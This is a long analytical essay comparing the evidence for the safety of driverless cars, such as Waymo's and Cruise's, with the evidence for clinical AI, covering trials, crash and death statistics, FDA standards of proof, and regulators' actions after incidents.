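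Emanuel and Baker-Butler then cite AMIE's results and Zeltzer's research on 461 real patient visits as evidence against the study. But AMIE's "patients" were also relaying someone else's case. Tu and colleagues recruited them from medical students, trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, who would know that "worst headache of my life" is a warning sign. If relaying a case makes a study unreliable, the AMIE simulation is unreliable too, and the bias probably favors AMIE.

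Specialists rated AMIE favorably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints, compared with 50% for doctors. Yet AMIE diagnosed just as well from the doctors' transcripts as from its own. The specialists may have been rewarding a thorough style of questioning that added little to the diagnosis.

The Boston study is a better answer to Bean and colleagues, because its patients described their own symptoms and AMIE's list usually included the right diagnosis. But the study doesn't show whether those patients would have known what to do if left alone with the list. That gap matters less for autonomous clinical AI that orders the tests itself than for a chatbot that leaves the decision to the user.

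The age of the models is another serious limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their figures are a poor estimate of how people do with today's chatbots. They expected newer models to do better on medical exams but didn't know whether users would benefit. Exam scores and simulated patients failed to predict how people did in their study, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with current models and, if possible, real patients.

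### What happens to patients

Breast cancer screening has produced medicine's closest equivalent to an injury crash rate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest.

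In early results, the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. Treating those cancers exposes women to unnecessary surgery and drugs.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the software were finding only harmless tumors and missing dangerous ones, the missed tumors should show up in this count.

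HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the lower rate with AI did not come from more false alarms.

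ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates work out to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than standard screening, and they succeeded. It may also be better, but this result doesn't establish that.

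The interval cancer rate resembles a crash rate because the event is clearly defined, researchers know how many women were screened, and the rate captures omissions, which most other measures miss. Both rates also include events that don't reflect poor performance. Some interval cancers grow quickly after a mammogram on which no radiologist could have found anything, and some cars are hit while waiting at a red light. In a randomized trial, both groups should have about the same number of these cancers.

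Few other areas of medicine could copy the method, because it requires a program that invites healthy people back on a schedule and can find out who developed cancer in between. Even then, the answer takes two years. The trial also tested radiologists working with software, and a radiologist read every mammogram, so it provides no direct evidence about software that works alone.

Outcomes are harder to use in general practice, where most patients recover whatever the clinician does. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

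After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the model prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This range rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Deaths and hospital admissions are more important outcomes, but they were too rare to compare confidently.

The model looked much more successful when experts reviewed 2,000 of the records. They were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the model's help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool at the same chain of clinics, covered 39,849 visits. Its reviewers counted 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

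Fewer errors on paper may still matter, since a better diagnosis could prevent harm more than 14 days after a visit. But Ranji warns that hospitals have made this assumption before. He writes that over decades of trying to improve care, they adopted many measures of good process, some closely linked to patients' health and others with little evidence behind them.

### Override rates and disengagements

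After a hospital installs clinical AI, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, how often clinicians reject the software's output. It is a mistake to treat a falling override rate as a sign that the software is improving. Chu told the cancer workshop in March 2026 that the self-driving car industry had already made a similar mistake.

For years, the headline figure for test cars in some states was miles per disengagement, the average distance a car drove before the test driver took over or the software handed over control. Chu complained that this figure mixes the software's skill with the driver's behavior. A nervous driver takes over often, which makes the software look bad. A driver who has learned the car's quirks takes over less often, so the figure improves even though the software hasn't changed. A company could also improve the figure by testing on easier roads.

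Override rates have the same problem. Suppose a hospital's software handles 1,000 cases a month and is wrong in 50 of them. At first the clinicians check its output carefully and override it in 60 cases. They catch 40 of the 50 errors, but they also replace 20 correct outputs with mistakes of their own. Five months later they trust the software and override it in only 20 cases.

| | First month | Sixth month |
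|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the software | 50 | 50 |
| Errors that clinicians correct | 40 | 15 |
| Correct outputs that clinicians reject | 20 | 5 |
| Override rate | 6% | 2% |
| Errors that reach patients | 30 | 40 |

The override rate has fallen by two-thirds, but the software's error rate is still 5% and more errors reach patients. A manager who saw only the override rate would probably think the software had improved. The rate could also rise when the software hasn't changed, for example if clinicians read about an error at another hospital and became more cautious.

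Chu wants measures that human behavior can't distort. For cancer AI, he suggests using the software's uncertainty scores to decide which cases need review. These scores may help direct doctors' attention, but they don't measure safety, because the software can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty. The Waymo figures Chu recommends, such as injury crashes per million miles, measure actual harm. Interval cancers are a much closer equivalent to those figures than uncertainty scores are.

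Where no such figure exists, a hospital could ask doctors to assess a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output, then compare the answers. The physicians in Kano did something similar when they examined patients before seeing the AI-assisted plans. This method costs more than counting overrides, and the doctors will sometimes be wrong, but the results don't depend on how much the staff trust the software.

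### Better than which doctor?

In the fall of 2026, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Taken literally, this compares AI with the best doctor in America. It is also a claim about knowledge, and the British study showed that a model's knowledge may do little to help the person using it.

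Researchers usually compare AI with whichever doctors they can recruit. The magazine Reason describes a study in Science in which OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed emergency patients from the information available when they arrived. Its diagnosis was exactly or very nearly right in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two experienced doctors. The model's lead is impressive, especially since o1 is now an old model, but two doctors are too few to represent the profession. Brodeur, who worked on that study and the one in Boston, said that "humans should be the ultimate baseline", but this doesn't specify which humans.

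The conditions of the comparison matter as much as the choice of doctor. In a Microsoft study described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), an AI system reached the correct diagnosis in difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. This is a fair test of what doctors know from memory, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how it compares with doctors who can look things up.

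For a health system, the most relevant baseline is usually the ordinary care that the software would replace, including doctors' mistakes. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite estimates that American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age. Software could be worse than an excellent specialist and still be better than ordinary care. A patient who already sees such a specialist would have no reason to switch, just as a careful driver may gain less than average from a robotaxi.

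Ordinary care also differs from place to place. MASAI compared AI-supported screening with reading by two radiologists because that is the standard in Sweden. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so the baseline there would be easier for the same software to beat.

The baseline will also rise as doctors start using AI. Beating a doctor who works alone will then matter less than beating one with good software. Wachter expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disputes that ranking. Medical Economics notes that most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, as the essay concedes, and that two of its authors have financial stakes in medical AI companies.

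Many patients don't have the choice that Wachter and his critics are arguing about. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The language model in their trial cost about four cents per patient. Software may be worth using for someone who would otherwise see nobody, even if it is clearly worse than a doctor.

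Suppose doctors detect a treatable disease in 90 of every 100 people who have it, and an AI system detects it in 80. If everyone can see a doctor, replacing doctors with the AI means ten more missed cases. If only half can see a doctor, doctors detect 45 cases. Using the AI for everyone would raise the total to 80, but using it only for the people without a doctor would raise it to 85. A shortage of doctors is therefore a good argument for giving AI to people who have no doctor, and a weaker argument for replacing the doctors that other patients already see.

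The calculation assumes that somebody can treat the people the AI identifies. It also ignores false alarms, which could fill the few available appointments with healthy people. And software isn't always better than nothing. In the British study, the control group, who also had no doctor, did at least as well as the people with chatbots.

Access to care is central to a dispute in Utah, where the startup Doctronic is testing software that renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first phase, a human approves every renewal. In April 2026, the state medical board asked for the program to be suspended, warning that it could put patients at risk. Doctronic's founders replied that relying on a health system that can't meet demand was the greater risk, according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026).

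But patients who need a renewal have already had a prescription from someone. Without the software, some would run out of medicine and others would wait a day for their usual clinic to approve a refill. The founders' argument is strong for the first group and weak for the second, so its overall strength depends on how many patients are in each.

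## How much evidence is enough before release

Before a driverless car or an autonomous medical program goes into use, its maker or a regulator has to decide how strong the evidence of its safety must be. The worst harms are the hardest to test for because they are rare. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death, so a company could test a car for years without a death and still know little about how often it would kill someone.

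### How many miles without a death

In 2016, *Driving to Safety* calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock wrote it for RAND, an American policy research institute.

The simplest case is a car that has no fatal crash at all during testing. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. When n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a car with a death rate of F would very probably have killed someone by then. If the test car has killed nobody, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below F. Solving for n gives:

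n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ F ≈ 3 ÷ F

The approximation works because F is very small. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

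The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. That standard would require 64 million miles without a death, while 99% would require 422 million.

They also asked how far imperfect cars would have to drive. These are their answers, all at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
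| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if the cars have no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that cars which are 20% better than people really are better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row are so large because it takes many events to detect a small difference between two low rates. Over 11 billion miles, cars that were 20% better than people would still be involved in about 99 deaths, so a company can't collect that evidence without the deaths it would like to rule out in advance.

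Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could never establish safety before release. Their arithmetic still holds, but the fleet of 100 cars they assumed is out of date because Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week. Those cars carry paying passengers on public streets, so the evidence has arrived after release.

### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND minimum. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes. Slotkin recounts that in one of them, in January 2025, a driver going about 98 miles per hour in San Francisco caused a seven-car collision that hit an empty Waymo and killed someone in another vehicle. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

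The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's account in the *NHTSA SGO crash report*, its car was slowing for a right turn when a motorcycle hit its rear corner and the rider fell into the road. A hit-and-run driver then killed the rider.

A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 miles per hour (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). The police said nobody was at fault. The number of deaths may since have risen to four, because a November 16 crash involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

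Only the first two deaths can be used to calculate a rate, because Waymo's mileage figure ends in June and covers five metropolitan areas. It excludes Dallas, where Waymo has carried passengers since February.

Two deaths in 271 million miles are too few to show that the cars are safer than people. At the national rate that Chu cites for 2023, one fatal crash every 79.4 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.4 fatal crashes over the same distance. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, gives the chance of exactly k crashes as e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where m is the average. With an average of 3.4, the chances of zero, one and two crashes add up to 34%, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do at least this well about a third of the time. Adding the Dallas crash without its miles raises the figure to 55%.

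The true rate of fatal crashes for Waymo's cars could be anywhere from 93% below the national rate to about double it.

The national rate is also a poor baseline. It counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, and the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Adjusting for this raises the expected count from 3.4 to about 6 and lowers the chance of two or fewer to about 6%. The adjustment probably favors Waymo too much, because many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways.

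Waymo looks better if we count only the deaths that a driver caused. Slotkin reports that its cars weren't at fault in either crash. Most fatal crashes have one driver who is mainly to blame, so human drivers cause very roughly one fatal crash per 79.4 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 3% chance of causing none in 271 million miles, low enough that researchers would normally call Waymo's result significant. But if the right human rate for these streets were a quarter lower, the chance would be 8%, and they normally wouldn't.

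With only two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 500 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national one, and with three it would need about 616 million. It is already clear that Waymo's injury rate is lower than that of human drivers, because the difference is about 80% and no plausible correction to the human baseline would eliminate it.

We can reasonably expect deaths to fall along with injuries, and some direct evidence supports this. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused all of these crashes, so the simulation can't show how often the software would cause a death in a way that a human wouldn't.

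### Rare harm in medicine

The same formula works for patients. Suppose a program adjusts drug doses, and doctors fear it might cause a fatal overdose in one patient in 10,000. The program would have to treat about 30,000 patients (3 divided by 0.0001) without a fatal overdose before its makers could rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

Few trials of clinical AI are anywhere near that size. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, a physician watched 100 conversations and never had to stop one. That is encouraging, but a program that needs stopping in 3% of conversations could produce the same result. MASAI was much larger, with about 53,000 women in its AI group, but a harm that never occurred in that group could still have a rate of up to about one in 18,000.

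The 30,000 figure also holds only if the harm never happens without the software. If doctors already cause a fatal overdose in one patient out of 10,000, the software doesn't need a perfect record, but proving that it is better than the doctors becomes much harder. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, showing a 20% improvement would take about 1.2 million patients.

The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, argued in 2016 that safety would be harder to measure in medicine than on the roads. Many medical procedures are far less common than car trips, and many errors don't have to be reported. A trial may not solve this, because doctors probably perform better than usual when they know researchers are watching.

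The argument about numbers is strongest for uncommon procedures. For routine work such as reading mammograms or renewing prescriptions, software could reach 30,000 patients quickly. Medicine also has large archives of scans from patients whose later diagnoses are known, and researchers can test software on these scans without putting anyone at risk. Archives are less useful for testing treatment, because they don't show what would have happened if a patient had taken a different drug.

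Doctors and regulators have long accepted some uncertainty about rare harms. New drugs usually go on sale after trials in a few thousand people, so doctors discover a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 only afterward, if at all. A regulator that required proof about such rare harms before releasing clinical AI would be holding it to a stricter standard than drugs.

### Four standards of proof

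Since nobody can prove the absence of rare harms in advance, regulators and companies rely on other kinds of evidence. Four standards are in use for cars and medical devices:

| Standard | What the maker must show before release | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification, for American cars | The vehicle meets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags | The maker |
| Safety case, for some driverless cars | A structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable | The maker, sometimes with outside auditors |
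| Similarity, for most medical devices that the FDA reviews | The device is as safe and effective as one already on the market | The FDA |
| Prospective trial, for some new kinds of device | The device reaches scores set in advance, on newly recruited patients | The FDA |

Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes, because a federal standard sets a stopping distance that anyone can measure. If the maker is wrong, NHTSA can force a recall. But no federal standard covers how well software drives, so a company's certification of a driverless car doesn't cover the software's driving ability.

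**A safety case** fills some of that gap. Waymo's starts from the goal that the car should pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this goal down by hazard, sets acceptance criteria for each, and checks every new version of the software against them. A safety case for eye-screening software might include the claim that the software rarely misses disease that needs treatment. A narrower claim, such as that the software rejects blurred photographs, would support the first and need its own test results. A skeptical reviewer could then look for the claim with the weakest support.

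Chu recommends safety cases for cancer AI. He would include tests on representative groups of patients, a way to return to an earlier version of the software, and open reporting of incidents. He also wants the people who validate a system to be separate from those who build it. This separation matters because a company that writes its own safety case also chooses which hazards to list and how much risk to call reasonable.

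**Similarity** is the FDA's usual standard. The maker names an older device with the same intended use and shows that any differences don't raise new questions about safety. This often requires no clinical trial. The standard makes sense for a new thermometer, but two programs with the same purpose can make different mistakes. On the roads, a similarity rule could have allowed Cruise's cars because of Waymo's record, although Cruise's crash rate in San Francisco was much higher.

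**A prospective trial** is more demanding. The best-known example in clinical AI tested IDx-DR, the eye-disease software now called LumineticsCore. Michael Abràmoff and his team published the results in 2018. He founded the company that makes the software and also co-wrote the Saenz paper.

The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Before the trial, they locked the software and set its passing scores. It had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others. Clinic staff took the retinal photographs, and specialists at a separate reading center made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. The software detected 87% and cleared 91%. The FDA authorized it that April.

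Setting the passing scores in advance prevented the company from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the data. Still, IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, and the margin of error for its detection rate extended down to about 82%, below the passing score. The trial measured accuracy, not whether fewer people went blind, and it didn't compare the software with ordinary doctors.

A trial of 900 people was large enough to answer its main question because retinopathy is common among people with diabetes. It could not have ruled out a harm that affects fewer than one patient in 300. That gap was tolerable for this product because the disease usually advances slowly and the next screening may find what the last one missed. With a program that adjusts insulin doses, an error can harm the patient before anyone has a chance to correct it.

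Later eye-screening programs could claim similarity to IDx-DR, but when the FDA created the category, it also required them to supply clinical performance data. This combination seems better than either standard alone, because the first product has to establish what good performance is and later ones have to show with their own data that they achieve it.

### Clinical software that needs no review

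Some clinical software doesn't have to meet any of these standards. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it doesn't analyze medical images or signals and if the professional can check the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed its reading of the law. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a professional a single recommendation generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce its requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that reads scans, or that diagnoses or treats patients without a professional, still needs review.

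A language model that comments on a clinician's notes, like the models in the Kenyan and Nigerian trials, could probably be used in American clinics without the FDA seeing any evidence that it works. The exemption depends on the clinician catching the software's mistakes. If clinicians don't check carefully, the software is closer to autonomous than its label suggests.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

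A standard of proof also needs a threshold for how safe the evidence must show the system to be. American federal law sets none for driverless cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall.

The phrase is close to the one British courts use to decide whether a person has driven carelessly. It excludes drunk and distracted drivers, which answers one of the main objections to Waymo's figures. But without a crash rate for careful drivers, no company can show statistically that it has matched them.

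A stricter threshold also requires more evidence. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, a car would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as they are, instead of the 275 million needed to match the average driver. In practice, British regulators will have to judge how a car handles particular situations and whether its safety case is convincing. A court makes a similar judgment when it asks how a careful driver would have handled a particular junction.

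### Would a drug trial have stopped by now?

People on both sides of the argument over driverless cars appeal to the rules for testing drugs. The security expert Bruce Schneier presented two of these appeals together in a blog post, *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025).

Slotkin wrote in the New York Times that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. He thinks the evidence for driverless cars has reached that point. In an extract in NextDraft's *A Bum Steer*, he urges Americans to treat the cars as a public health intervention.

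The comparison with a clinical trial is fairly good for injuries. A reduction of around 80% is larger than the effect in most trials, and the IIHS found much the same without relying on Waymo's analysis. But Slotkin also cites the 39,000 Americans who die on the roads each year, and the comparison is weaker for deaths. If deaths were the trial's main outcome, nobody would stop it early because there had been two when 3.4 were expected.

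A drug trial also has protections that Waymo's record lacks. An independent committee reviews the results on a fixed schedule, under rules the researchers wrote beforehand. Early reviews require stronger evidence, because repeated checking makes an impressive result more likely to appear by chance. Waymo regularly updates its own comparison without such a rule. This hardly matters for injuries, where the gap is enormous, but it could matter for deaths if people announced success the first time the difference became statistically significant at the 5% level.

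When a trial ends early because the drug works, the results justify giving that drug to similar patients, but not giving them a competitor's drug. Similarly, Waymo's results support putting more Waymo cars on similar streets, but they don't support deploying Tesla's cars or driving in snow, which is rare in the cities covered by Waymo's data.

Schneier quotes a writer who makes the opposite argument, and whose book about driverless cars, *Driving Intelligence*, was then about to be published. The writer is disturbed by the deaths and injuries in trials of autonomous vehicles around the world, and says a drug trial with so many deaths "would surely have been halted". The writer adds that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

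Several of Schneier's readers objected that this is why trials have control groups. Patients die in many cancer trials, and researchers stop when too many die on the new drug compared with the old treatment. This reply is correct about cancer but less convincing for trials in healthy volunteers. One reader recalled a British trial in which about six healthy young men suffered organ failure soon after an injection, and the researchers stopped immediately. They didn't need a control group, because healthy young men don't normally suffer organ failure.

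Road deaths are more like cancer deaths, since they happen every day even without driverless cars. We can't conclude from a count of deaths involving driverless cars that the cars are dangerous without comparing it with the death rate for human drivers. The worldwide total also mixes different technologies. For example, the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a human safety driver behind the wheel.

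The call for crash investigations is better supported. Drug companies must report unexpected deaths promptly, and researchers examine each one to see whether the drug caused it. A single crash can reveal a defect long before the overall crash rate changes, so a low rate isn't a reason to skip the investigation.

### Randomization and consent

Neither argument from drug trials deals with the lack of randomization. In a drug trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. Driverless cars and human drivers differ in where and when they drive. Waymo adjusts its baseline for location but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

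A ride-hailing company with both driverless and human-driven cars could run a randomized trial by asking riders to accept either kind and assigning the cars at random. The two groups of trips would then cover the same streets at the same hours. At Waymo's published rates, 10 million miles in each group would produce about 38 injury crashes with human drivers and seven with driverless cars. That difference would be clear, but the trial would be far too small to measure deaths. The researchers would also need to include the empty miles between rides.

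Patients in a drug trial agree to take part after hearing about the risks. A person who orders a robotaxi accepts some risk in a similar way, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers don't. None of the three people who died in the crashes in San Francisco, Tempe and Dallas was riding in a Waymo.

This difference is real, but it doesn't show that driverless cars wrong the people around them. Nobody asks pedestrians for consent before licensing a teenager, either. Pedestrians can reasonably demand that a new kind of driver not add to the danger they already face. According to Waymo, its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, pedestrians are among those who benefit most, even though they never consented.

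Nobody has that figure before release, though, and the people on the street bear the risk of finding it out. They can't consent individually, so elected officials have to decide for them. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence about cars than about a treatment that affects only a willing patient, and to keep the first trials small.

Patients do not always consent to the use of AI in their care. A hospital can install software that sorts a queue of scans without asking the patients, who then face a risk they did not agree to, much as pedestrians do with self-driving cars. If the software wrongly moves one patient to the front, others wait longer, and they may never learn that software was involved.

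### The case for releasing cars that are only slightly safer

While a company waits for better evidence or better software, people continue to die in ordinary crashes. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many lives an earlier release could save. They compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with releasing them when they were 75% or 90% safer.

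*Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, in Canadian Underwriter, reports on a comparison of early release with waiting across 500 scenarios for how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than early release. In the scenarios most favorable to waiting, the two policies saved about the same number of lives, and in some others waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also did better over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions.

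Part of this result is arithmetic, because a car that is 10% safer than the driver it replaces reduces deaths a little with every mile it drives. The rest comes from Kalra and Groves's assumption that cars would improve faster on the road than in development.

The earlier RAND study shows that the 10% policy has a practical problem, because nobody could tell when a car had reached that level of safety. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, and showing the same for injuries would take more than 700 million. A company that believed its car was 10% safer could easily be wrong, and the car might be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced.

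The 10% policy could still save lives on average if companies' estimates were right on average, but companies have a strong incentive to be optimistic. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, followed by rules that change as evidence comes in, which would limit the damage from a mistake. Staged licenses are one way to do this.

Public reaction could also undo the benefits of early release. Suppose driverless cars cover a fifth of all miles driven in a country with 39,000 road deaths a year. If they were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 780 lives a year, or 3,900 over five years. Now suppose public anger over their crashes takes them off the road for a year, just as a version that is 75% safer becomes ready. That version would have saved 5,850 lives during the year, more than the earlier one saved in five. A delay of about eight months would cancel the gain.

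Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is. But none of the 500 scenarios can have included a backlash this damaging to early release, because waiting never saved more lives in the long term. The study is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for releasing a car at the first sign that it beats the average driver. Waymo cites the study to explain why it didn't wait for perfect technology, but its own record suggests that a company can make its cars much more than 10% safer than the average driver before it expands.

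The assumption that early release leads to better later versions is harder to apply to medicine. A driverless car records its own crashes and near misses, and engineers can use those records to improve every car in the fleet. Makers of clinical software rarely find out about the tumors it misses. The FDA has developed a way for companies to plan some updates in advance, but a company still has to find errors before it can correct them. Unless hospitals follow up on patients and report what happened, releasing clinical AI early may help current patients without improving the next version.

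## Why regulators stop cars with good accident records

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, has twice restricted a company's cars while the company was claiming they had fewer crashes than human drivers. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, and it based neither decision on a crash rate.

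### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

In the spring of 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have been in similar conditions. The claim was open to dispute, since a later comparison with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco put Cruise's crash rate well above theirs. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it agreed.

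On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but it struck her, ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull the car out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the driver who first hit her fled.

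The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to study the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. The crash counts once in a crash rate, with or without the dragging.

Cruise employees met officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging later from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on Cruise's behalf, found that employees had meant to play it in full but had internet trouble in some meetings, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of the crash report it sent to NHTSA.

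The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's testing rules before 2026, in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, also covered "any act or omission" by a company or its employees that made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, so the DMV could judge how Cruise's staff behaved as well as how its cars drove. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

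In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

General Motors said it closed Cruise because the business still needed a lot of time and money and faced growing competition. Cruise had by then returned to a few cities outside California with human drivers at the wheel, so the suspension wasn't the only reason for the closure. But because of the suspension, Cruise lost its most important market and more than a year of driverless operation while Waymo kept expanding.

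### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. By the following autumn, it used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of its cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and entered pre-planned work zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognize the work zone, had given too much weight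 to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

SFist (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his Waymo had driven through cones at highway speed, swerved around trucks and left the police behind, and wrote that he "felt utterly helpless". This is one man's account, but Waymo's description of the defect also includes driving "at speed" in construction zones.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall the software in 3,871 cars. On June 17 it sent NHTSA the first version of its recall report, which gave little detail about the improvements it promised. By June 29 every driverless car had new software meant to recognize work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down inside them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and passengers were getting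 freeway rides again by late July (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

In August, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

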